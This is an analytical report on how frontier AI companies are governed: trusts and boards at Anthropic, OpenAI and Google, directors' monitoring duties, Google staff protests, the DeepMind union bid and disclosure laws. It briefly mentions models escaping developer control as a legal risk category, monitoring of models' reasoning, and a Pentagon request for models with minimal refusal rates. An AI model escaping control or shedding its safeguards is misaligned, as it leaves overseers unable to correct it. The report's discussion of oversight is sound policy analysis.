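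Engineers can sometimes reach directors without going through management. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed that work with board members as well as executives, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. The three deny breaking OpenAI's rules, and they asked the company to specify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Employees who are unsure of the rules will probably be slower to contact a director, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

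### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors, though the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the original design, the Trust would start with one of five board seats and gain more as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. The trustees choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, so he has now served in the oversight structures of two rival companies.

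Anthropic's trustees have no general veto over contracts or model releases. The company must notify them of some actions that would greatly alter it, and its board must consult them before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy. Trustees who objected to a Pentagon contract could complain to the board. If the board ignored them, they could replace the directors they had elected, and a majority of the new board could dismiss Amodei.

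This threat is powerful but slow to carry out. Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, too little time for the trustees to rebuild the board. The Trust's influence depends more on whether executives keep the trustees informed now because they expect to need their goodwill later. The public evidence on the Pentagon dispute does little to show whether they do.

Stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, under "failsafe" provisions described in Anthropic's 2023 announcement. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment, and there is a good argument for including such provisions, because trustees who appoint their own successors answer to almost nobody and could make serious mistakes.

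The exit also limits the Trust's power, because investors could overrule the trustees if they blocked something that nearly all investors wanted. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety commitments, made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He complained that Anthropic had not published the details an outsider would need to judge how easily stockholders could do this. The risk depends on who holds the votes as well as on the size of the supermajority. Anthropic's planned sale of shares could bring in investors who are less attached to the Trust than the company's founders and early employees are.

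OpenAI's arrangement is better protected on this point. The Foundation itself decides whether to give up the shares that let it appoint the company's directors, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to materially reduce the shares' rights. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, an overlap the Trust was meant to avoid.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

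DeepMind's founders spent years after the sale to Google seeking some independence from it. They wanted a partly independent board and a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year and left the ethical oversight of DeepMind's work to a council made up mostly of Google executives.

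If DeepMind's founders had secured an independent board, it might have had to consider the April 2026 agreement before Google could supply Gemini to the Pentagon's classified networks. Google's opposition to such a board was understandable, because it had paid for DeepMind's research for years and the founders were asking it to hand control of the results to directors it could not remove. The board might also have refused to let Google use DeepMind's models in its own products.

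Alphabet's share structure makes it hard for anyone else to impose such a board. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares and together hold just over half the votes, so they can elect every director. A shareholder resolution on military AI would fail if both opposed it, even if every other shareholder voted in favour. Alphabet's directors still have legal duties to the company, but in a serious dispute with Pichai they would need to know what the founders thought.

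Hassabis came to believe that being trusted and included in decisions works better than formal structures. OpenAI's crisis is good evidence for this view, since a nonprofit board with full legal control removed the chief executive and had to take him back within days. Someone the chief executive trusts can also raise problems that no rule anticipated, and can hear about a plan while it is still vague, whereas a committee may not see it until the contract is nearly ready to sign.

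Turner's reply responds to Hassabis's description of Google's AI principles as a weighing of benefits against harms. Turner argues that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. On this view, taking part in decisions is least useful when the participants are under pressure, because they can find reasons for whatever they are about to agree to. The title of machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch's own response, *Trust is not Governance*, summarizes the disagreement.

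Turner is right that a rule is better than discretion when the pressure is foreseeable, as it was at Google by February 2026. But his own plan also depended on trusting one person, Jeff Dean, who left Google in the same month that Hassabis gave up the leadership of DeepMind. Hassabis may have as much influence in his new job, but staff who relied on him having a say in decisions have no way to check. If Google had given DeepMind's board a written right to review military contracts, that right would have remained after both men left their posts.

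A written right to see military contracts before they were signed would not have been enough by itself, since OpenAI's directors had plenty of rights in 2022 and still did not hear about ChatGPT before its release. But it would have given Google's researchers something definite to ask about in March 2026, when their managers could only tell them to trust the leadership.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to maintain a system that brings them the information they need about their company. A Delaware judge described this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned illegal payments at a health-care company. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors can breach it by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Honest mistakes do not breach the duty, and shareholders rarely win such cases.

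Two later cases made the duty more demanding for risks central to a company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received several positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to report them to the board. The directors pointed out that the company followed food regulations and had regular inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because those arrangements did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety.

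A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning in 2021 when refusing to dismiss a claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. Managers decided when to tell the directors about safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

By analogy with Boeing, the board of a frontier developer should have its own source of information about model safety. OpenAI's committee is the kind of body Boeing lacked. If the committee really has no staff and executives decide what it hears, it would be a weaker defence, though probably enough to show that the directors had made some attempt.

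The duty would probably not reach a lawful but contested contract. Delaware courts have mostly applied it to illegal conduct and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. In 2009, a judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have monitored the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. Signing an "any lawful use" agreement is not in itself illegal. If the directors knew about the contract and approved it, a court would treat the approval as a business decision and defer to it. If they didn't know about it, a shareholder would still have to connect their ignorance to some illegal conduct by the company.

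A published safety commitment is easier to bring within the duty when the law requires the company to keep it. Not For Private Gain points out that under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own frontier safety framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A board that never asked whether the company was following its framework would look more like Blue Bell's. But the companies usually put their red lines on surveillance and weapons in other documents, so SB 53 would not help much with the Pentagon agreements.

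The duty also applies to executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers must report serious warning signs in their area to their superiors or the board. A head of safety who learned that a deployment was breaking the law would have to report it, even if the chief executive preferred silence. Most engineers who know how the safeguards work are not officers, so the duty does not apply to them.

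Even a weak duty gives directors a reason to keep records. Blue Bell's shareholders used their right to inspect the company's books, and their case rested partly on the lack of any discussion of food safety in the board's minutes. A careful general counsel will therefore want the minutes to show that directors asked about the company's main risks. OpenAI's and Google's board minutes are not public, but they might show whether directors discussed the Pentagon agreements.

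xAI has fewer of these arrangements than the other three. It gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX, which moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's decisions do not bind the courts that would hear a case against its directors. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a witness critical of OpenAI, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She had not worked at xAI, so her opinion is weak evidence about its practices. But xAI has no known counterpart to the Foundation or the Trust, so its technical staff have no independent body above Musk to which they could take an objection.

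## What employees can do, and what it has achieved

Employees who have no way to reach a board can still create problems for executives over the decisions they make. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher says that staff leverage was never "very direct" and always meant pointing out a problem and making a controversial project so burdensome that the company no longer thought it worthwhile.

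With an internal petition, employees can show executives how many of them object while the company can still change course in private. An open letter also risks embarrassing the company in front of customers and recruits. A court brief lets employees give a judge their expert opinion without their company's approval. A recognised union can make the company negotiate and can threaten a strike. The company may struggle to replace someone who resigns, but resignation works best as a threat. Once the person has gone, the company gains little by changing its mind unless others are about to follow.

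### From Maven to Nimbus

Google's exit from Project Maven in 2018 is the standard example of a successful employee protest. Thousands of employees signed a petition against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Google published its AI principles that June, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the principles and its lack of some certifications.

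The protest had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other suppliers. The protesters won a ban on weapons work, but it lasted less than seven years.

Staff got a very different response in April 2024, when they held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers. Google has said the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. Police arrested nine protesters. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week, and kept the contract.

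Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Occupying an executive's office is much more drastic than signing a letter, so the dismissals do not show that Google would punish a signatory. There is no known report of Google dismissing anyone for signing the 2026 letters. But Sundar Pichai told staff after the sit-ins that Google was a business and no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", which could discourage milder protests too.

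### What changed after 2018

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining position. This is probably true of many Google engineers, but it is only a partial explanation, because staff who feared for their jobs were evidently still willing to sign a petition, at least one about layoffs. In July 2026, union leaders gave Pichai a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is several times as many as signed that spring's letter about classified work.

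The labour market explains even less at DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries about losing people. Steinhorn's article appeared in a pro-union newsletter, but rival laboratories have recruited Google's researchers, which supports her on this point.

Google also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that in 2026 some staff did not know about the letter against the Pentagon deal.

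Competition for contracts has reduced what a refusal can achieve. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so it could replace Google easily, and Google's managers could describe the terms as normal for the industry. A refusal had also become more dangerous than in 2018, when Google risked losing Pentagon business, because the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

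Google had become less accommodating before the Pentagon threatened anyone, although government pressure is the most obvious difference between the two years. It fired the Nimbus protesters under the Biden administration and deleted its ban on weapons work a year before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. The threat probably made Google's leaders less willing to reverse a course they had already chosen.

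### The petition to Jeff Dean

In late February 2026 Alex Turner wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do all he could to prevent a deal that crossed certain "basic red lines". Turner believed Dean already shared the signatories' concerns, and wanted him to know he would have support if he confronted Pichai.

Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels, so he noted which colleagues reacted with a heart to his posts about the Pentagon and wrote to them privately.

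Press reports say more than 100 people signed the petition, while Turner says about 250 did. Reporters most likely saw an early count, since Turner says he collected signatures over a day or two. He also describes the signatories sometimes as DeepMind staff and sometimes as staff of DeepMind and Google Research, so part of the gap could come from someone counting only one group. Outsiders cannot check either number because he asked people not to share the petition outside the company.

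The signatories limited their demand on surveillance to Americans, matching Anthropic's red line. They explained in a footnote that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but had left this out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets the concession, because they made it before negotiations began. Dean took a public stand the following month, but nothing published shows that he brought the petition's demand to Pichai.

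### The letter to Pichai

The April letter had more than 600 signatures when Google signed its agreement. About a week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had around a thousand. That is about half of one per cent of the roughly 190,000 people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Maven petition gathered thousands of signatures when the company was about half its present size.

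The letter asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, which would have ruled out defending military networks as well as choosing targets. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to no line. Some other signatories may have felt the same. A demand this broad is easy to understand and sign, but Google could not have satisfied the signatories by offering better contract terms.

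Employees at both OpenAI and Google objected to their companies' agreements, but only OpenAI is known to have amended its own in response to criticism. OpenAI was also losing customers, and it had a stronger bargaining position once the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic. Google's deal attracted much less public attention. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered, but they give little reason to think staff letters alone can change a contract.

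### The court brief

In March 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. In it, AI professionals at rival companies, including OpenAI and Google, told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. A judge might discount that argument from Anthropic, which had money at stake, but these signatories were supporting a competitor.

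Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. He also asked Dean to sign, and Dean's signature attracted the most attention. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not, although Turner had suggested it to the company's lawyers.

Nothing public shows whether the brief influenced Judge Lin, who ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. It may have had more effect on Google's negotiations. On 18 March The New York Times cited one former official with knowledge of the talks, who said the employees' signatures had made some officials warier of relying on Google because they recalled the Maven protests. Some officials worried that Google might agree to broad use and later back out.

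Turner thinks his recruiting contributed to this hesitation, which is plausible, but the Pentagon still signed with Google less than six weeks later. Its worry may even have worked against the employees, since a customer who fears that a supplier will back out has a reason to demand firmer terms. However, no evidence connects the brief with Google's lack of a veto or its promise to adjust its filters, and the Pentagon wanted broad terms from everyone.

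### Who resigned, and why

Four people are publicly known to have left Google over its military work since the agreement.

| | Role | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, DeepMind | June | Could not stay in good conscience after Google signed without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance |
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security | August, after serving notice from June | "Management has lost its moral compass" |
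| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, DeepMind | October | Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for safe use in military and classified settings |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, DeepMind | 20 October | Military contracts with the US and Israel; no longer believed the technology would benefit society overall |

*Only choice to resign* (2026) describes a Google director, apparently Mayrhofer, who said he had signed an open letter in 2018 and that the Pentagon deal contradicted the AI principles Pichai published that year. Google had already deleted the relevant principles, so he was objecting to that deletion as much as to the contract.

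Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power efficiently through electricity grids. According to Biddle, she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She left Google almost six months later. In her resignation letter she objected to the race to deploy AI agents in general, so a better Pentagon contract might not have kept her.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC reported in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Some may have left without saying why. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. It did not say whether anyone with technical expertise had reviewed the April agreement before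 it was signed, the kind of oversight Kirsch found lacking.

None of the resignations is known to have changed a military contract, including Caitlin Kalinowski's at OpenAI, which came after the company had announced its amendment. But Liguori did make progress on employment terms by publishing DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause for existing contracts too, which would leave future critics freer to speak.

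Jeff Dean's departure in August is a separate matter. He left to found a company with three other senior Google researchers, and neither he nor Google announced any link with the Pentagon agreement. Some at Google speculated that the contract had influenced him. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, a Google spokesperson says that Dean's exit and Demis Hassabis's change of role, announced the same day, "were not connected", but this doesn't address the contract. Dean may have had several reasons, but wanting to start a company is enough to explain his departure.

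### Whether a few stars have more leverage than hundreds of signatories

Turner decided early on that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers like him resigned. He thought AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so ten of them, or perhaps Dean alone, could do more than a large petition. He found several senior employees who signalled they would support Dean if Dean confronted Pichai.

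He also kept the core group small because a company can respond to several senior people threatening to leave together by offering each a large retention bonus. Once a few accept, the others may lose their nerve. But a company can also make a generous offer to one person, and a plan that depends on one person fails if that person declines to take part. Turner's prospects dropped sharply when Dean did not take up his proposal.

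Some evidence supports Turner's view. Dean's signature on the court brief drew attention that hundreds of less famous names might not have attracted. At OpenAI in 2023, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever supplied the documents that led the board to dismiss Sam Altman.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days, even though Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been among the directors who dismissed him. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and carrying it out would have left OpenAI with almost no staff. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares, so their success is weak evidence of what staff would risk for a contract clause.

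A petition commits its signatories to very little, even when thousands sign. The OpenAI employees, by contrast, had told the board what they would do if it refused. Dean could have made a similar threat alone, but there is no evidence that he did, so his influence on the Pentagon agreement remains untested. His later departure doesn't test it either, because he left for another reason and made no public demand when he did.

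Google has also kept developing Gemini after losing some of its best-known researchers, including one of the project's co-leads. Their departures may have hurt Google badly, but it could survive them. Turner is probably right that Pichai would have listened to Dean more carefully than to six hundred signatories, but it is much less certain that Pichai would have risked Anthropic's fate to keep Dean.

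### The union bid at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff can seek union recognition under British law, an option that does not depend on any one person. If the company refuses, their union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order recognition.

The unions were seeking recognition at Google before the Pentagon dispute. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* appealed to staff worried about the 2023 layoffs, pay and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application for recognition at Google UK by Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson said that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

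The campaign at DeepMind began after Google deleted its ban on weapons work in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. In early May 2026, 98 per cent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted in a ballot backed a request for union recognition. Published reports do not give the number of voters, and there was no vote of all staff.

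The organisers want Google to restore the ban and end its work with the US and Israeli militaries. Nolan reported that they also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A researcher hoped a union might gain a place in Google's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board.

DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend.

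The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee first decides whether an application may proceed, and most do, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). If the union and employer cannot agree on which workers the union would represent, the committee then decides. As of 1 December, staff expected a ballot soon but had not voted. Estimates of how many people the unions would represent range from 1,000 to 1,200.

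Another union, Prospect, is recruiting at Google. The company agreed to let Prospect into its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to Stan (2026) in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

Even if staff vote for the union, Google may not have to discuss the Pentagon with it. When the committee orders recognition, British law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to cover more. Google has used this wording since May, when it declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues a union could not negotiate over which contracts or technologies staff work on.

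Google appears to be right about the compulsory part of bargaining. A right to refuse certain projects is probably the organisers' most realistic demand, because it concerns an individual's working conditions and Google could grant it without cancelling a contract. To get more, they would need a credible threat to strike. The CWU has spoken of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Liguori argues that AI companies could not withstand such strikes because their models need continuous maintenance. But Google also develops Gemini in California, so a strike in London might only slow the work.

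### What protest costs

Most engineers who object to their work never strike or sign a protest letter. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents, including people at nonprofits and companies outside the technology industry. The engineers named their own ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work and surveillance. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Insecurity in their own lives and their employers' incentives held them back.

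The study did not use a random sample, so it cannot show how common each concern is, and its interviews predate the Pentagon agreements. But it helps explain why a company can receive few complaints about a project that many of its engineers dislike. Its recommendation to give engineers collective power, as well as help in spotting ethical problems, also fits what happened at Google. Turner had identified the problem in detail by March but had no way to make anyone act on it.

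Employees who protest can lose a lot even if nobody dismisses them. Turner used his holiday to write his proposal and was unemployed when he published his account, having turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff in London have complained about legally binding limits on what they may tell the public. The law protects some people who report wrongdoing, but it usually doesn't protect an engineer who objects to a lawful contract on moral grounds.

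Resignations also leave fewer informed critics inside. Turner had noticed that the military might have nobody trained to monitor Gemini's reasoning, and Kirsch had written about weaknesses in Google's governance while he still worked there. Neither can now question a manager about the next contract. Turner doubts that this loss matters much, because the people who stayed obtained no binding terms in April. He has a point about that contract, but someone who stays may still spot a faulty safeguard or warn colleagues about an amendment.

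Executives also have a fair reason to be wary of the protesters, because the people who sign letters care most about the issue and may not represent their colleagues. Several Google workers were disappointed when the company left the drone-swarm contest, and nobody organised a petition for them. The 98 per cent vote at DeepMind included only people who had already joined the union. A ballot of all the London staff would include those who disagree, but they would be voting on whether they want a union, not on whether Google should work for the Pentagon.

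## What the law and outside evaluators require companies to reveal

A few recent laws require AI developers to publish safety documents, and they protect some employees who report violations. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish part of what they find. Both the laws and the evaluations focus mainly on catastrophic risks from the models, so they rarely cover military contracts.

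### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI as a large developer from public information. That is probably out of date, but outsiders may still struggle to tell which companies must comply, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train their models.

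SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deploying a model, and uses outside assessors, along with the "internal governance practices" that ensure these things happen. The law does not specify those practices, so a company could probably comply by writing that the chief executive makes every decision.

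A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI's 30-day promise therefore only matches the legal minimum, while Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the day they take effect goes further.

The duty does not cover other published commitments. It would not have applied when Google and OpenAI deleted their bans on weapons and military work, because those bans were in Google's AI principles and OpenAI's usage policy, which are not frameworks for catastrophic risk.

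SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition wouldn't cover a manager who wrongly assures staff that the company won't sign a Pentagon contract, because that assurance concerns neither subject.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for OpenAI or Google, but a public finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules could hurt it more by driving away customers and recruits.

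### What a contract triggers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute to more than $1 billion of damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
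- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which is almost exactly what an "any lawful use" contract permits. If the Pentagon uses a model lawfully, the resulting deaths do not count, however many there are. Unlawful use could count, but only if the model did one of the things on the list. Officials who illegally compiled profiles of millions of Americans would fall outside the definition, because surveillance by itself does not injure anyone or destroy property.

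The table shows what SB 53 would require of a large developer that signed a contract to put its model on a classified network.

| Duty | Would the contract trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a changed framework and the reasons | Only if the company changes its framework to fit the contract |
| Publish a transparency report on a model | Only if the customer gets a new or substantially modified model |
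| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Only if one occurs, such as a loss of control that injures someone |
| Send California summaries of the risks from internal use | No, because the customer's use is not internal |
| Comply with the existing framework | The duty already applies, and the contract could lead the company to break it |

A military contract is more likely to trigger the transparency report than any other duty. Copying an existing model onto a classified network would not require a new report, but retraining the model for the customer might, if the change is substantial. The Pentagon wanted "Mission Models" with minimal refusal rates from OpenAI, and these could well have counted as substantially modified. Developers have some control over whether a change counts as substantial, because they describe in their own frameworks how they decide this.

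Even then, the public might learn little. The report has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so a company can leave out an exception for one customer. The company may also redact details for national security, but it must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. If a Pentagon agreement prohibited OpenAI from disclosing that a modified model existed, the agreement would probably prevail. California had a good reason to include this exception, because a state has little power to regulate what the federal government buys. But the exception lets a company and a federal agency cancel a duty to the public through a contract the public may never see.

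### Which employees SB 53 protects

An older section of California's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. Because SB 53 made the frameworks legally binding, this protection now covers employees who report that a large developer is ignoring its framework.

"Covered employees" get broader protection. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. They may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI says that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

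| Who objects | Complaint | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware leader | The company rushed a contract before settling its limits | No, because haste is legal and is not a catastrophic risk |
| Researcher | The military may use the model for surveillance or weapons | Usually not, because the act leaves out lawful federal activity |
| Safety engineer | The company skipped a step that its framework requires | Yes, if the report goes to one of the permitted recipients |

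The hardware leader's complaint resembles Caitlin Kalinowski's. She resigned and did not allege retaliation, so she may not have needed protection. But if a colleague had posted the same criticism on X and stayed at OpenAI, SB 53 would not have stopped the company from firing them for it.

The researcher might gain protection by reporting a different problem, such as the one Alex Turner raised about monitoring a model's reasoning on an isolated network. If a company's framework promises this monitoring for every deployment, and the company installs the model where monitoring is impossible, the researcher could report a breach of the framework. The complaint would be legitimate, but it wouldn't address the moral objection to the contract. It would also depend on the exact wording of the framework, which the company writes.

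The safety engineer can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them personally. A chief executive therefore cannot simply keep these reports from the board, and directors who ignore them would find it harder to argue that they had tried to monitor the company. OpenAI settled its Pentagon terms in about three days, however, so the quarterly schedule is too slow for a decision like that.

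If the company then demotes the engineer, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. If she does, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order, and the judge has to consider whether the company's treatment of her would frighten other employees. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so a lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

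Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with making companies remind staff of their rights. The law's protections still have large gaps. They do not explicitly cover disclosures to the public, even when danger is imminent, and they leave out contractors, who often do safety testing. SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous reporting channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. An engineer with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

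California's labour law covers only employees whose contracts fall under it, which probably excludes most of DeepMind's researchers in London.

The public cannot yet tell how often employees have made reports under SB 53, because those reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general must publish anonymised summaries each year, beginning in 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

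New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company based in California is subject to it if New Yorkers use its models.

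The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. They define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York, like California, will require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they approach catastrophic risk.

New York's act differs from California's law most in who administers it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules as well as enforce the act. The department could therefore respond to a vague framework by requiring more detail, whereas California's attorney general can only sue over a violation of the existing law. The department could not extend the act to every military contract,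 but it might be able to ask for a clearer account of who approves a deployment.

Employees in New York also have better general protection than those in California. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law protects contractors and covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to a single person and no law has been broken. An engineer in New York who thought a model was too unreliable for a particular task would have a better chance of protection than a colleague in San Francisco, although "we should not work for the Pentagon" would still be a moral objection rather than a report of danger.

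### The EU's code of practice and its military exclusion

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

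The code is more specific than SB 53 about who is responsible for what. Signatories promise to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. A board committee might oversee the risks, while named managers are responsible for particular ones. A company that followed the code would have an identifiable person to answer for a failed safeguard.

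It also gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk, including letting staff challenge decisions, telling them every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks. But the main risks every signatory has to assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company would have to assess surveillance only if it identified surveillance as a further risk.

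The AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those from private companies. A version of Gemini that Google supplied only to armed forces would therefore be excluded. The act still covers the version Google sells to European businesses, even if Google also sells the model to the Pentagon. European regulators can ask how Google manages Gemini's general risks, but the act gives them almost no power over the Pentagon's use of it.

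Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and protects some disclosures to the public, for example when there is an imminent danger. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it also covers family members, unlike SB 53. The directive doesn't cover DeepMind's researchers in London either, because Britain has left the EU.

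### Proposals in Washington

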